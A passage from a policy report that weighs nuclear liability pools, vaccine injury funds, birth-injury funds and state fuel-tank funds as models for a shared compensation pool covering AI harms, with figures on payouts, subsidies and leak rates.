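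An AI developer could not easily provide collateral on that scale. A clearing house can calculate a member's exposure every day from market prices and their past movements, but nobody can calculate the largest loss a new model might cause. Collateral for a very large loss would also shut out smaller developers, as an asset requirement would. A pool could still require a smaller deposit and raise it when a developer releases a more capable model or gains many more deployers.

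The speed of clearing is also hard to reproduce for AI harms. Nasdaq knew the size of its loss within days because it could sell Aas's positions. A developer can withdraw a harmful model from its own servers, but people may keep discovering injuries for years, and courts may take years more to decide who is liable. Meanwhile, the pool's managers would not know how much money it had left. Even in finance, selling a failed member's positions works poorly when there are few buyers. After the Aas default, some clearing banks concluded that certain futures were not fit for clearing, according to *Nasdaq auction failure ignites anti-clearing backlash*.

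The last step of the waterfall has no acceptable equivalent in a compensation pool for AI harms. A clearing house can cut the gains of winning traders, who chose to trade there and knew the rules. An AI accident has no winners to charge, so a pool that ran out of money would need a backstop to avoid cutting payments to victims.

Other features would carry over more easily to an AI pool. The pool could make its operator lose money before the careful members do, cap retrospective calls, and charge more to a member whose failure could use up the fund. It could keep separate funds for different kinds of risk, as Nasdaq now does, so that a company making medical software would not pay for a rival's cyberattack. It could also rehearse a large claim to test whether members could raise the cash in time.

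## How nuclear operators share the cost of an accident

If a nuclear reactor in the United States has a serious accident, the owners of all the other large reactors may have to help pay for the harm to the public. Unlike members of a clearing house, who put money into a shared fund beforehand, reactor owners pay their share only after an accident. The arrangement grew out of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to Trout, electricity companies had largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance.

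### From $500 million to $16.3 billion

The first layer is ordinary insurance. Each site carries $500 million of liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies that share the risk. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*, that is the most the insurers will ever pay for the site, and the limit does not renew each year.

The second layer is money collected from reactor owners after an accident. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* sets the maximum at $158.026 million per reactor for one accident. The pool has 95 reactors, 94 of them operating, so this layer can raise $15.0 billion. If a court finds that the damage may exceed both layers, owners can owe a surcharge of up to 5%, for up to $750 million more.

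The table applies these layers to two accidents, in billions of dollars. In the larger one, the public loses about as much as it did in the Fukushima disaster in Japan.

| Who pays | Available | $10 billion accident | $90 billion accident |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The site's insurers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Owners of the 95 reactors | 15.0 | 9.5 | 15.0 |
| The same owners, through the surcharge | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
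| Congress, if it chooses to | No set amount | 0 | Up to 73.7 |

Congress has promised only to consider further relief if the money runs out. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the Act does not say where the funding for that relief would come from.

The calls would also take years to collect, because an owner pays at most $24.714 million a year per reactor for each accident. The pool can therefore raise about $2.3 billion a year. In the $10 billion accident, each owner owes $100 million per reactor and pays it in five yearly installments. The annual limit protects the owners' finances, but victims may have to wait unless somebody lends the pool money.

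The regulations deal fairly well with the risk that an owner won't pay. Each owner must show every year that it could pay if called on, for example with a letter of credit or proof of enough cash flow. If it still doesn't pay, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, can pay on its behalf, place a claim on its property and eventually cancel its license.

These amounts had not changed by August 2026. In March the NRC extended the rules to reactors licensed under a new set of regulations, but did not change the amounts for large reactors. The next inflation adjustment is due in 2028, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Congress has renewed the Act until the end of 2065.

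### What the owner is liable for

The Act channels the cost of an accident to the reactor's owner. A victim may still sue a company that supplied a faulty valve, but the owner's insurance and the pool cover what that company owes. Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family could not claim on its home insurance.

After a severe release of radiation, which the law calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence," the owner must also give up most of its legal defenses. Victims must still prove that the accident harmed them, but not that the owner was careless. In return, the owner's liability is capped at the total of the private layers, currently about $16.3 billion.

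Investors do not always trust this protection. Japan agreed in March 2026 to help finance $40 billion of small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, but its lenders feared being held liable for a meltdown. American officials assured the lenders that they would not be liable, but had not put that assurance into legal form by July, according to a Financial Times report excerpted in nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026).

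Reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts stay outside the pool. They carry between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance under the standard formula, and the government pays for further damage up to a total of $560 million. For some of the newest designs, taxpayers therefore pay for this further damage instead of other reactor owners. An AI pool that exempted small developers would similarly not cover the harm they cause.

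### Payments after Three Mile Island

The largest claims under the Act came from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, they also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million of insurance available.

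From 1957 to 2024, insurers paid about $507 million in losses and expenses over some 249 alleged incidents of all kinds. The first layer, insurance, worked quickly in a modest emergency. No accident has ever exceeded that layer, so the shared layer, in which reactor owners pay for a competitor's accident, has never been used.

The accident cost the plant's owner much more than it cost the insurers covering harm to the public. Cleaning up the damaged reactor took about $1 billion, of which property insurance covered only $300 million. Other owners realized they had the same gap in their coverage, and two new institutions followed.

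### Inspectors from rival companies

The owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after a presidential commission urged the industry to police itself. NEI Insight (1999), an industry newsletter, quotes Bill Lee, the president of Duke Power, on what they had learned: "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us." Member companies fund INPO, and their chief executives sit on its board. INPO has about 300 staff and another 60 on loan from the industry (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

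The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. It found that a team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. They spent two weeks on site and several more weeks preparing for the inspection and writing up the results.

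INPO then gave each site a grade from 1 (best) to 5. It kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president read them out in private to all 26 chief executives. Any executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it immediately. About 40% of sites received a 1 and 10–15% received a 3 or 4. A 5 meant shutting the plant down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

INPO could also bypass a company's chief executive. According to Trout, it once told a company's board and the NRC about warnings the company had ignored, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive and the chief operating officer.

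The other institution is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that insures its members' own plants rather than the public. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site to stabilize and decontaminate a damaged reactor, and only NEIL sells it. *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* reports that NEIL holds enough money for two losses at its full limit. NEIL's members must belong to INPO. Membership in INPO is nominally voluntary, but INPO has considerable power because an owner that left could lose insurance it needs to keep operating.

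Safety ratings are only loosely linked to premiums. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that insurers refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge, but this does not amount to a fixed discount for a good rating. American Nuclear Insurers does its own inspections and can add a surcharge for a poor result. Its ratings correlate with NRC reports and INPO's safety index, so they probably reflect real differences in safety.

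But the surcharge applies to a small liability premium, which averaged about $1.5 million per site in 2025. Jeff Place of INPO told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. An owner whose carelessness doubled its premium would therefore lose less than it would from a single extra shutdown.

### Did sharing losses make reactors safer?

Price-Anderson makes owners pay for each other's accidents, but the dates don't fit well with the idea that this is why they police each other. When the owners founded INPO, a call could cost them at most $5 million per reactor. Congress raised the maximum to $63 million only in 1988.

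Even today's calls give owners only a weak financial motive. The latest government estimate mentioned earlier, one serious incident in 20,000 reactor years, implies one about every 210 years across 95 reactors. If every such incident used up the whole second layer, owners would pay an average of about $750,000 per reactor per year, again far less than one emergency shutdown costs.

Owners have more to fear from an accident's effect on public opinion than from what they would owe the public liability pool. Fukushima halted the nuclear revival many had expected in the United States and led Germany to close its reactors. Trout lists this shared dependence on public trust, along with peer pressure and the constant threat of regulation, among the conditions that made self-policing work. Owners also share the cost of damage to each other's plants through NEIL. The pool probably adds to these motives,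 but it is unlikely to be the main one.

The evidence that INPO improved safety is encouraging but incomplete. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a detailed history of how the industry changed after Three Mile Island, Rees judges its self-regulation a surprising success. Camacho describes 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But owners profit from both, so they might have wanted the same improvements even without shared losses.

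*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) finds that the rate of nuclear accidents and incidents also fell worldwide from the 1970s onward, and dropped significantly after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The drop suggests that a frightening accident can make operators more careful whatever their liability rules. But operators responded to Chernobyl by founding an international association that, like INPO, shares lessons between plants, so peer review may have contributed there too.

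Researchers cannot easily separate INPO's effect from that of federal regulation, because every American company with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO and answers to the NRC. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's trade association, credits the regulator, INPO, the companies' own culture and a greater focus on measured risk.

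INPO's influence also depends partly on the NRC, since a company that ignores INPO's inspectors may soon face the regulator. The oil spill commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but not replace it. As a warning, the commission cited a voluntary program that began in 2004 and left large American investment banks to assess their own risks. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission called the program "fundamentally flawed" when he shut it down in 2008.

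The balance between NRC oversight and INPO peer review may soon change. The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, which its chair defends partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal to rewrite the licensing rules. Only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors has joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. If the companies outside INPO have more incidents than its members, that would be some evidence that peer review improves safety, though untried designs might have more incidents anyway.

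### What the cap and the flat calls cost

Price-Anderson gives owners little direct reason to limit the harm they might do to the public. If the $10 billion accident happened at a company with only one reactor, that company would owe $100 million, or 1% of the harm, and the owner of a reactor a thousand miles away would owe the same.

Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* (2016) objects that this gives owners no incentive to consider the cost of hazards specific to their own plants. An accident near a big city would harm far more people than one in a remote area, but the maximum call is the same for both. The formula for smaller reactors is more sensible in this respect, because it can double the required insurance where many people live nearby.

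The economist Anthony Heyes acknowledges in the magazine Regulation (2002) that the owner would also lose its reactor and its reputation, but argues that these losses would be far smaller than the $100 billion of damage the worst accident could cause. He sees safety regulation as the main substitute for the missing liability, though he is sceptical of regulators too.

The cap is a subsidy because it spares owners the cost of insuring against larger accidents. The table shows estimates of the subsidy's value in millions of dollars per reactor per year, not adjusted for inflation.

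| Estimate | Yearly subsidy per reactor |
|---|---:|
| Dubin and Rothwell, before 1982 | 60 |
| Dubin and Rothwell, after the 1988 changes | 22 |
| The same estimate after Heyes and Liston-Heyes's correction | 2.2 to 5.5 |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2008 | 0.6 |

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the value of the protection above the liability cap. They fitted a curve for losses between the first $160 million of cover, using the premiums that owners paid for it, and a worst-case loss, using the NRC's estimate of its probability. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on that paper, showed that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten.

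Heyes later warned readers not to rely on either figure, including his own. The method assumes insurers know the true risk and charge accordingly, but he thought nobody knew it. He said the real subsidy could easily be ten times his estimate.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* based its estimate on engineering studies instead of premiums. It assumed that an accident causing about $500 billion of damage would happen three times in 100 million years, and put the average cost at about $600,000 a year. Multiplying the assumed damage by its frequency gives only $15,000 a year, so the $600,000 estimate must include other accidents or use a frequency that the document does not state. The office cautions against treating its result as precise. It adds that even $6 million a year would raise the cost of electricity from a new plant by only about 1%.

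The larger the subsidy, the more the cap might discourage safety. If the subsidy is $600,000 a year, a precaution that halved the risk would save the people who bear losses above the cap an average of $300,000 a year, and an owner might skip it if it cost slightly more than the owner would save. If the subsidy is $22 million, the same precaution would save them $11 million a year, and the lost incentive would be serious. No one has measured how owners respond to the cap.

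### Unlimited liability at Fukushima

When a tsunami led to meltdowns at three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, Japanese law made the plant's operator, TEPCO, liable without limit and without proof of fault. But the law required TEPCO to hold only ¥120 billion of cover for the site, about $1.5 billion at the time. Damages to the public have since exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service.

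TEPCO could not pay on that scale. In September 2011 the government set up a fund that borrows with state support, gives TEPCO money to compensate victims, and collects yearly contributions from TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators. For several years from 2013, the regular contributions totalled ¥163 billion a year (about $1.7 billion), and TEPCO paid roughly a third of that. At that rate, reaching $90 billion would take more than 50 years, although TEPCO also makes extra payments. The government put another ¥1 trillion into TEPCO in 2012 and took control of it.

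TEPCO's unlimited liability therefore extended only to what it owned, and a rescue followed. TEPCO was clearly a judgment-proof firm, which suggests that abolishing the American cap would do little for victims unless owners also had to hold more insurance. The Japanese fund paid victims, but it was created too late to encourage monitoring. Before the accident, the other operators had no reason to expect to pay for TEPCO's mistakes, so they had no financial reason to check whether its sea wall was high enough. They later passed much of their share on to customers through electricity prices.

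The American scheme would also fall short after a disaster of that size, but the shortfall depends on how many accidents the law counts. If three meltdowns at one site were a single incident, the private layers would pay $16.3 billion. The Congressional Research Service counts them as three. Owners would then have to contribute three times, for a total of almost $500 million per reactor, and the private layers would pay $47.8 billion.

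Earth Track, which campaigns against energy subsidies, calculates that Fukushima's liabilities are more than 15 times the American pool. That figure uses the official estimate of cleanup costs, but in the United States separate property insurance would pay first for cleaning up the plant itself. For harm to the public alone, $90 billion is between two and six times what the private layers would pay.

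### Why AI is a harder case

The nuclear scheme is a popular model for AI proposals, but an AI pool would have far fewer members. If $15 billion were divided equally, each of 95 reactors would owe about $158 million, while each of five AI developers would owe $3 billion. A bill that large would give developers a stronger reason to monitor their rivals, but some might be unable to pay it.

AI developers also compete more fiercely than nuclear operators do. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can compare reactors because its members all report the same data, and few of them lose customers by sharing it. New reactor companies guard their designs more closely, and some will talk to INPO only after negotiating confidentiality agreements. The blogger Jack Devanney complains that big utilities control INPO and have little interest in welcoming new competitors. A pool run by the leading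 AI developers could have the same problem, so startups and outsiders should have some say in its safety rules.

A reactor owner that refuses to pay its share of an accident's costs when called on can lose its license, and one that ignores the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations risks trouble with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. AI developers do not need a comparable operating license, so a pool would have to rely on contracts or a law requiring membership.

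AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. Trout and colleagues estimate that developing a system, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months for AI agents and about 50 years for nuclear plants. They expect the shorter cycle to help insurers learn quickly. That should be true for common failures, but an inspection every two years would miss about three generations of models, and a good grade for one model might be a poor guide to the next.

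A reactor holds a known amount of radioactive material in one place, which puts some physical limit on the damage. A common-cause loss from a faulty AI model has no such limit. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident for insurance purposes. Engineers can measure a release of radiation. An AI pool would need an equally clear trigger for payment, or its members could argue for years about whether they owed anything.

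## How vaccine injury funds pay without proof of fault

After a reactor accident, victims must still prove that the radiation harmed them. For certain listed injuries, the federal no-fault fund for Americans who fall ill after a routine vaccination does not require proof that the vaccine was the cause.

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, largely to keep manufacturers in business. *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, describes a surge of lawsuits in the late 1970s and 1980s, caused partly by sensational television programs about injured children. Some manufacturers stopped making vaccines and the rest raised their prices. Congress shielded manufacturers from most lawsuits and set up the fund to compensate injured people instead.

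### From petition to payment

A claim begins with a petition to the US Court of Federal Claims. The defendant is the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), not the manufacturer. Petitioners generally have three years from the first symptom to file. The injury must have lasted more than six months, required both a hospital stay and surgery, or caused death. Doctors at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the agency that runs the program, review the medical records. If the two sides don't settle, the case is decided by one of eight special masters, court officers who act much like judges.

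The special master first checks the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine, with a time limit for each. For example, it lists shoulder injuries that begin within 48 hours of a flu shot. If a patient's injury fits the definition and the time limit, the law presumes that the vaccination caused it unless the government proves another cause.

People with other injuries must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), they need a medical theory linking the two, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and a plausible interval between vaccination and injury.

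The fund pays for medical care and lost earnings with no overall cap, but at most $250,000 for pain and suffering and a fixed $250,000 for a death. Congress has never raised these amounts, and inflation has cut their value by more than half. The fund also pays reasonable legal fees, even for a losing petition if it had a reasonable basis, and lawyers cannot charge their clients anything more.

A petitioner who accepts an award gives up the right to sue the manufacturer. One who rejects it, or who withdraws after 240 days without a decision, can still sue, though the law limits the claims they can bring.

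The money comes from a tax of $0.75 per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A flu shot is taxed $0.75, and a combined measles, mumps and rubella shot is taxed $2.25.

### Thirty thousand petitions

According to HRSA's *Data & Statistics*, people had filed 30,096 petitions by August 1, 2026. The program had compensated 13,310 and dismissed 13,360, and had spent about $5.7 billion on awards and legal fees. Deciding a petition takes two to three years on average.

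Petitioners have recently done much better than this even split, with the program compensating 80% of the petitions it decided in fiscal year 2025. KFF says a likely reason is that shoulder injuries were added to the table in 2017. The overall figure also includes thousands of autism claims that the program dismissed in 2011 and 2012 after finding no credible evidence that vaccines cause autism.

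Newer claims are smaller, which has made the program less efficient. The average award fell from about $400,000 in 2015 to $138,000 in 2025, while the lawyers' share of spending rose from 9% to 31%. A no-fault fund saves the cost of arguing about negligence, but the two sides can still spend a lot arguing about causation and the size of the award.

Settlements, which don't establish whether a vaccine caused the injury, made up 59% of the compensated petitions filed from 2006 to 2024. The government conceded another 36%, and a special master or judge decided the remaining 5%. The program compensated about two petitions per million doses over that period. The true rate of vaccine injury could be lower, because some settled petitions may involve injuries that vaccines didn't cause, or higher, because some injured people never file.

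The fund is financially healthy. It held $4.70 billion at the end of November 2025 (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*). In the 2025 fiscal year it earned more in interest ($169 million) than from the tax ($131 million). The main constraint is staffing. The law limits the program to eight special masters, although yearly filings rose 62% in the decade to 2025. More than 3,400 petitions were waiting in September 2025.

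### The emergency program

A separate fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, covers injuries from vaccines, drugs and devices that the government deploys in a public health emergency, including COVID-19 vaccines. Congress created it in 2005 and gave the companies involved even broader protection from lawsuits.

By June 1, 2026, the CICP had received 14,760 claims and decided 8,004, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). It had found 149 claims eligible and paid 90 of them. Another 45 were waiting for a decision on the amount, and 14 had no expenses that the program covers.

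The two programs differ in almost every rule that affects a claimant's chances.

| | Main program | Emergency program |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | Three years from first symptom | One year from receiving the product |
| Proof for an unlisted injury | More likely than not | "Compelling" evidence of direct cause |
| Table of presumed injuries | Covers 16 vaccine types | None for COVID-19 |
| Who decides | Special master, with appeals to courts | HRSA staff, with no appeal to a court |
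| Claimant's legal fees | Fund pays | Claimant pays |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Source of money | Tax on vaccines | Yearly decisions by Congress |
| Decided claims found eligible | 50% | 1.9% |

Missing medical records and missed deadlines account for 73% of the denials. The deadline runs from the day of the injection, so a person whose illness appears or is diagnosed months later may have little time left to file. A lawyer could have prevented many of these failures, but three-quarters of the payments so far have been under $10,000, and claimants who expect a small award have little reason to pay for a lawyer themselves.

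The rules on proof matter too. Among claims that the program either found eligible or rejected on medical grounds, 8% succeeded, still far below the main program's rate. The figure was 15% for products other than those for COVID-19. Most of those successes involved pandemic flu vaccines, which do have an injury table, but HRSA introduced it only in 2015, after most people had filed. Better medical evidence may therefore explain the difference equally well.

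The Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2025) notes that, without an injury table, each COVID-19 claimant must prove causation. This was especially hard at first because there was little research on the new vaccines. Some of the gap probably also reflects weaker claims, since COVID-19 vaccines attracted far more public suspicion than most.

The program was also unprepared for the number of claims. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reports in *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation* that the program had four staff when the pandemic began and accepted claims only by mail. It then received 27 times as many claims as in its first decade. By mid-2024, a claim that went through full medical review took an average of two years. Claimants could ask a separate panel to reconsider, but the panel had sent back only three of the 392 requests it had reviewed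 for another review.

### The fight over the table

HHS has been trying to change how both programs decide which injuries vaccines cause. Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* reports that the department planned to propose a COVID-19 injury table for the emergency program in November 2026. A table could make valid claims much easier to prove. But the Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has long questioned vaccine safety, and one lawyer warned that Kennedy might list injuries without good evidence and then argue that no court could review the decision.

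The *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from July, would instead let people with COVID-19 vaccine injuries use the main program. Earlier versions failed to pass.

The main program's table is harder to change because the Secretary must consult an advisory commission and give the public 180 days to comment. A petition in 2026 asked him to add hundreds of injuries, but legal and public health scholars replied that its evidence fell far short of the legal standard, according to George Washington University's *Public Health Law and Policy Experts Urge Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr* (2026). They feared that an influx of unjustified claims would delay valid ones. In October the table still listed 14 injuries, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*.

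The table also determines whether the fund stays solvent. If a common condition such as autism were added and 100,000 people won the average 2025 award, the fund would owe $13.8 billion, about three times what it holds. A fund that presumes causation for listed injuries therefore needs protection from political pressure to add injuries, and also to remove them, since a Secretary could do so to save money or please manufacturers.

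### What happened to manufacturers' care?

The tax gives manufacturers no reason to make vaccines safer. For example, two vaccines against the same disease might lead to one and four awards per million doses, respectively, with an average award of $300,000. The first would cost the fund $0.30 a dose and the second $1.20, but both manufacturers would pay $0.75 a dose in tax. If the second manufacturer redesigned its vaccine to match the first, the fund would save $0.90 a dose and the manufacturer would save nothing. With a risk-based contribution, the manufacturer would save the full $0.90.

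Flu and rotavirus vaccines carry the same tax, but of the petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, the program has compensated about 3 per million doses of flu vaccine and 0.4 per million doses of rotavirus vaccine. However, a higher tax on flu vaccine would not necessarily make it safer, because many of those awards are for shoulder injuries. These usually happen because the person giving the injection, who pays nothing into the fund, places the needle badly.

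HRSA combines the dose figures for each type of vaccine to keep individual companies' numbers confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from its statistics whether one company's flu vaccine, for example, leads to more awards than another's.

In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court removed most of the remaining threat of lawsuits over vaccine design. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures in 1992 after a vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The government removed her condition from the table a month before her parents filed their petition, which the special master rejected. The family then sued, arguing that the manufacturer should have sold a safer design. The Court ruled 6–2 that the 1986 law bars all such claims if the company made the vaccine properly and gave adequate warnings. The majority thought Congress had left design to regulators rather than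 juries. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that this left nobody to ensure that manufacturers kept up with scientific advances.

Her worry is reasonable, but the whooping cough vaccine is a poor example of what lawsuits achieve. Japan adopted a version with fewer side effects in 1981. American manufacturers faced ordinary lawsuits for most of the 1980s and still sold the older type. They switched during the 1990s, after the fund began. Fear of lawsuits may even have discouraged them from introducing a new product, though regulators also wanted more evidence that the newer vaccine worked.

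Surveillance has led to the withdrawal of at least one dangerous vaccine. Wyeth began selling RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, in 1998. Within a year, a national reporting system required by the 1986 law picked up cases of a serious bowel obstruction. Later research put the risk at roughly one in 10,000 vaccinated infants. Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October 1999, and the companies that developed later rotavirus vaccines each ran trials with more than 60,000 infants before approval.

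Regulators did this without the tax. They can inspect a factory, refuse to license a vaccine or stop recommending it, and any of these could cost the manufacturer far more than its injury claims would. But official attention can lapse. The task force that the 1986 law created to promote safer childhood vaccines stopped meeting in 1998, and HHS did not revive it until August 2025.

However, a statistical study by the economist Gayle DeLong, *Is "Delitigation" Associated with a Change in Product Safety?* (2018), found more reported adverse events for vaccines licensed after Congress restricted lawsuits than for older ones. This is weak evidence that the newer vaccines are less safe, because anyone can report a suspected reaction, the reports do not establish cause, and doctors tend to report more about new products. The reporting system also began only in 1990, so it does not cover the years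 when manufacturers faced ordinary lawsuits.

There is no good comparison group either, because every American manufacturer of these vaccines came under the program at the same time. The program's history suggests that products can be very safe under a flat tax when a strong regulator oversees them. It can't show whether vaccines would have been even safer if manufacturers had paid according to their products' safety records.

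### Birth injuries in Florida and Virginia

Virginia (1987) and Florida (1988) created similar funds for babies who suffer severe brain or spinal injuries during birth. Malpractice insurance for obstetricians had become expensive and hard to get, so both states took the most costly cases out of the courts.

Contributions are again mostly flat. In Florida, an obstetrician who joins pays $5,000 a year, most other doctors pay $250, and hospitals pay $50 per birth. An obstetrician with several injured patients pays the same as one with none. Virginia's system is similar, and both states can also charge insurers.

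Both funds exclude most birth injuries. Florida's covers only babies above a minimum weight who have permanent, substantial impairments, both mental and physical, caused by oxygen loss or physical injury during a hospital birth. It excludes genetic conditions. Families whose children qualify usually cannot sue. If a child has a severe physical disability but normal intelligence, the fund pays nothing, but the parents can still sue.

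In 2002, Virginia's legislative auditors concluded that the state's fund was actuarially unsound, meaning that its assets and expected income would not cover the lifetime care it had promised. Florida's fund had plenty of money, but its managers were reluctant to spend it. The Miami Herald and ProPublica reported in 2021 that the fund had accumulated nearly $1.5 billion while parents struggled to get equipment and nursing care for their children. State reviews found weaknesses in how the fund handled claims, and legislators raised the maximum payment to parents from $100,000 to $250,000 and gave a parent a seat on the board.

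The states intended medical regulators to keep doctors careful. Under the funds' rules, each petition goes to the authorities that license doctors, but the Miami Herald found that in Florida this rarely led to discipline. Florida's experience shows that a licensing authority can replace liability as a deterrent only if it acts on the cases it receives. The audits did not measure whether births became more dangerous, and studies of no-fault car insurance offer better evidence on whether such schemes cause accidents.

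### A table of AI harms?

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests borrowing from vaccine law to close gaps in AI liability. But the vaccine injury table is based on decades of studies of a product that people receive at a known time and in a standard dose. AI models change every few months, and two people may use the same model for different purposes.

A narrow table could still work for harms that leave a clear record. If an agent's log shows that it made a payment above its user's written limit, a fund could presume that the agent caused the loss and pay without asking who was careless. A rule would be much harder to write for someone whose depression worsened over months of talking to a chatbot. The conversations might be on record, but depression often worsens without a chatbot, and researchers don't yet know how much difference one makes. The fund would have to examine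 each of these claims individually.

An AI fund would therefore begin much as the emergency program did, with a new product, little research and possibly thousands of claims at once. To avoid the same results, it should pay claimants' legal fees, count the filing deadline from when the victim discovers the harm, and accept proof that the AI more likely than not caused it. It would also need extra staff available quickly after a common-cause loss.

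Copying the vaccine program's flat tax and its protection from lawsuits would be riskier. Vaccine manufacturers cannot sell a product until a regulator has reviewed the trials and approved it, but AI developers need no comparable license. An AI fund that charged every developer the same rate and barred victims from suing would remove much of the financial reason for care without adding another safeguard.

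The fund could instead pay the victim first and then recover the money from a developer whose system was clearly at fault. Where the cause remained uncertain, as in most vaccine settlements, it could raise the contributions of developers whose systems led to unusually many paid claims for their amount and type of use. It should also publish these claim rates by company so that customers could compare them. Developers would then have a reason to contest claims, however, which could slow payments and bring back some of the legal costs a no-fault fund is meant to avoid.

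## What happened to accidents and risk-taking when shared funds came or went

The American reactor pool and the vaccine fund each covered a whole industry at once, which left no similar firms outside them for comparison. Other shared funds began or ended in one state while neighboring states kept their old rules. These natural experiments are the strongest evidence on whether sharing losses makes firms careless, because they show what firms did when the law changed who would pay. Firms in the neighboring states provide a rough estimate of what would have happened without the change.

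### Michigan's fuel tanks

Underground fuel tanks at gas stations can rust and leak into drinking water. Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners to have at least $1 million of coverage for cleaning up leaks and compensating neighbors. Private insurance was scarce and expensive, so Michigan, Illinois and Indiana soon set up nearly identical state funds. Such funds got most of their money from fuel taxes. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was rusting steel or new fiberglass.

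By the mid-1990s, the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan's fund had $230 million in unpaid claims, according to North Carolina DEQ (2005), the environmental agency of another state with a struggling fund. Michigan stopped taking new claims in June 1995, and owners then had to buy private insurance.

The private insurers charged according to risk. At Zurich, one of these insurers, cover for a new tank with double walls cost $185 a year, while a tank with a single wall cost $1,850 once it was over 35 years old. A past leak raised the price by 10–20%.

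*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) followed about 236,000 tanks in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana from 1990 to 2003. Illinois and Indiana kept their funds and have climates similar to Michigan's, but Illinois is the main comparison because Indiana's records are less reliable. The table shows the average number of leaks per year for every 100 facilities, including closed ones. It leaves out 1995, when Michigan's rules changed midway through the year.

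| State | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Michigan (fund ended) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (fund continued) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (fund continued) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal standards were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell further than Illinois's, by 1.53 leaks per 100 facilities, or 23% of Michigan's original rate. Across about 26,000 facilities, that difference is roughly 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At an average of $125,000 per cleanup, Michigan avoided about $400 million in cleanup costs.

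The estimate of 3,200 assumes that, without the switch, Michigan's rate would have fallen by as many leaks per 100 facilities as Illinois's did. If it would instead have fallen by the same percentage, to 3.5 leaks per 100 facilities, the switch still had a large effect, preventing about 2,000 leaks and making Michigan's rate about 27% lower.

### Why the leaks fell

From 1990 to 2003, the share of facilities in use fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois, so Michigan's improvement did not come simply from closing more stations than Illinois did.

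About half of Michigan's extra improvement came from stations that stayed open throughout. Their leak rate fell by 57%, compared with 41% for similar stations in Illinois. The other half came from stations that eventually closed. In Michigan these had been much more likely to leak, and the state's leak-prone stations closed at a faster rate after 1995.

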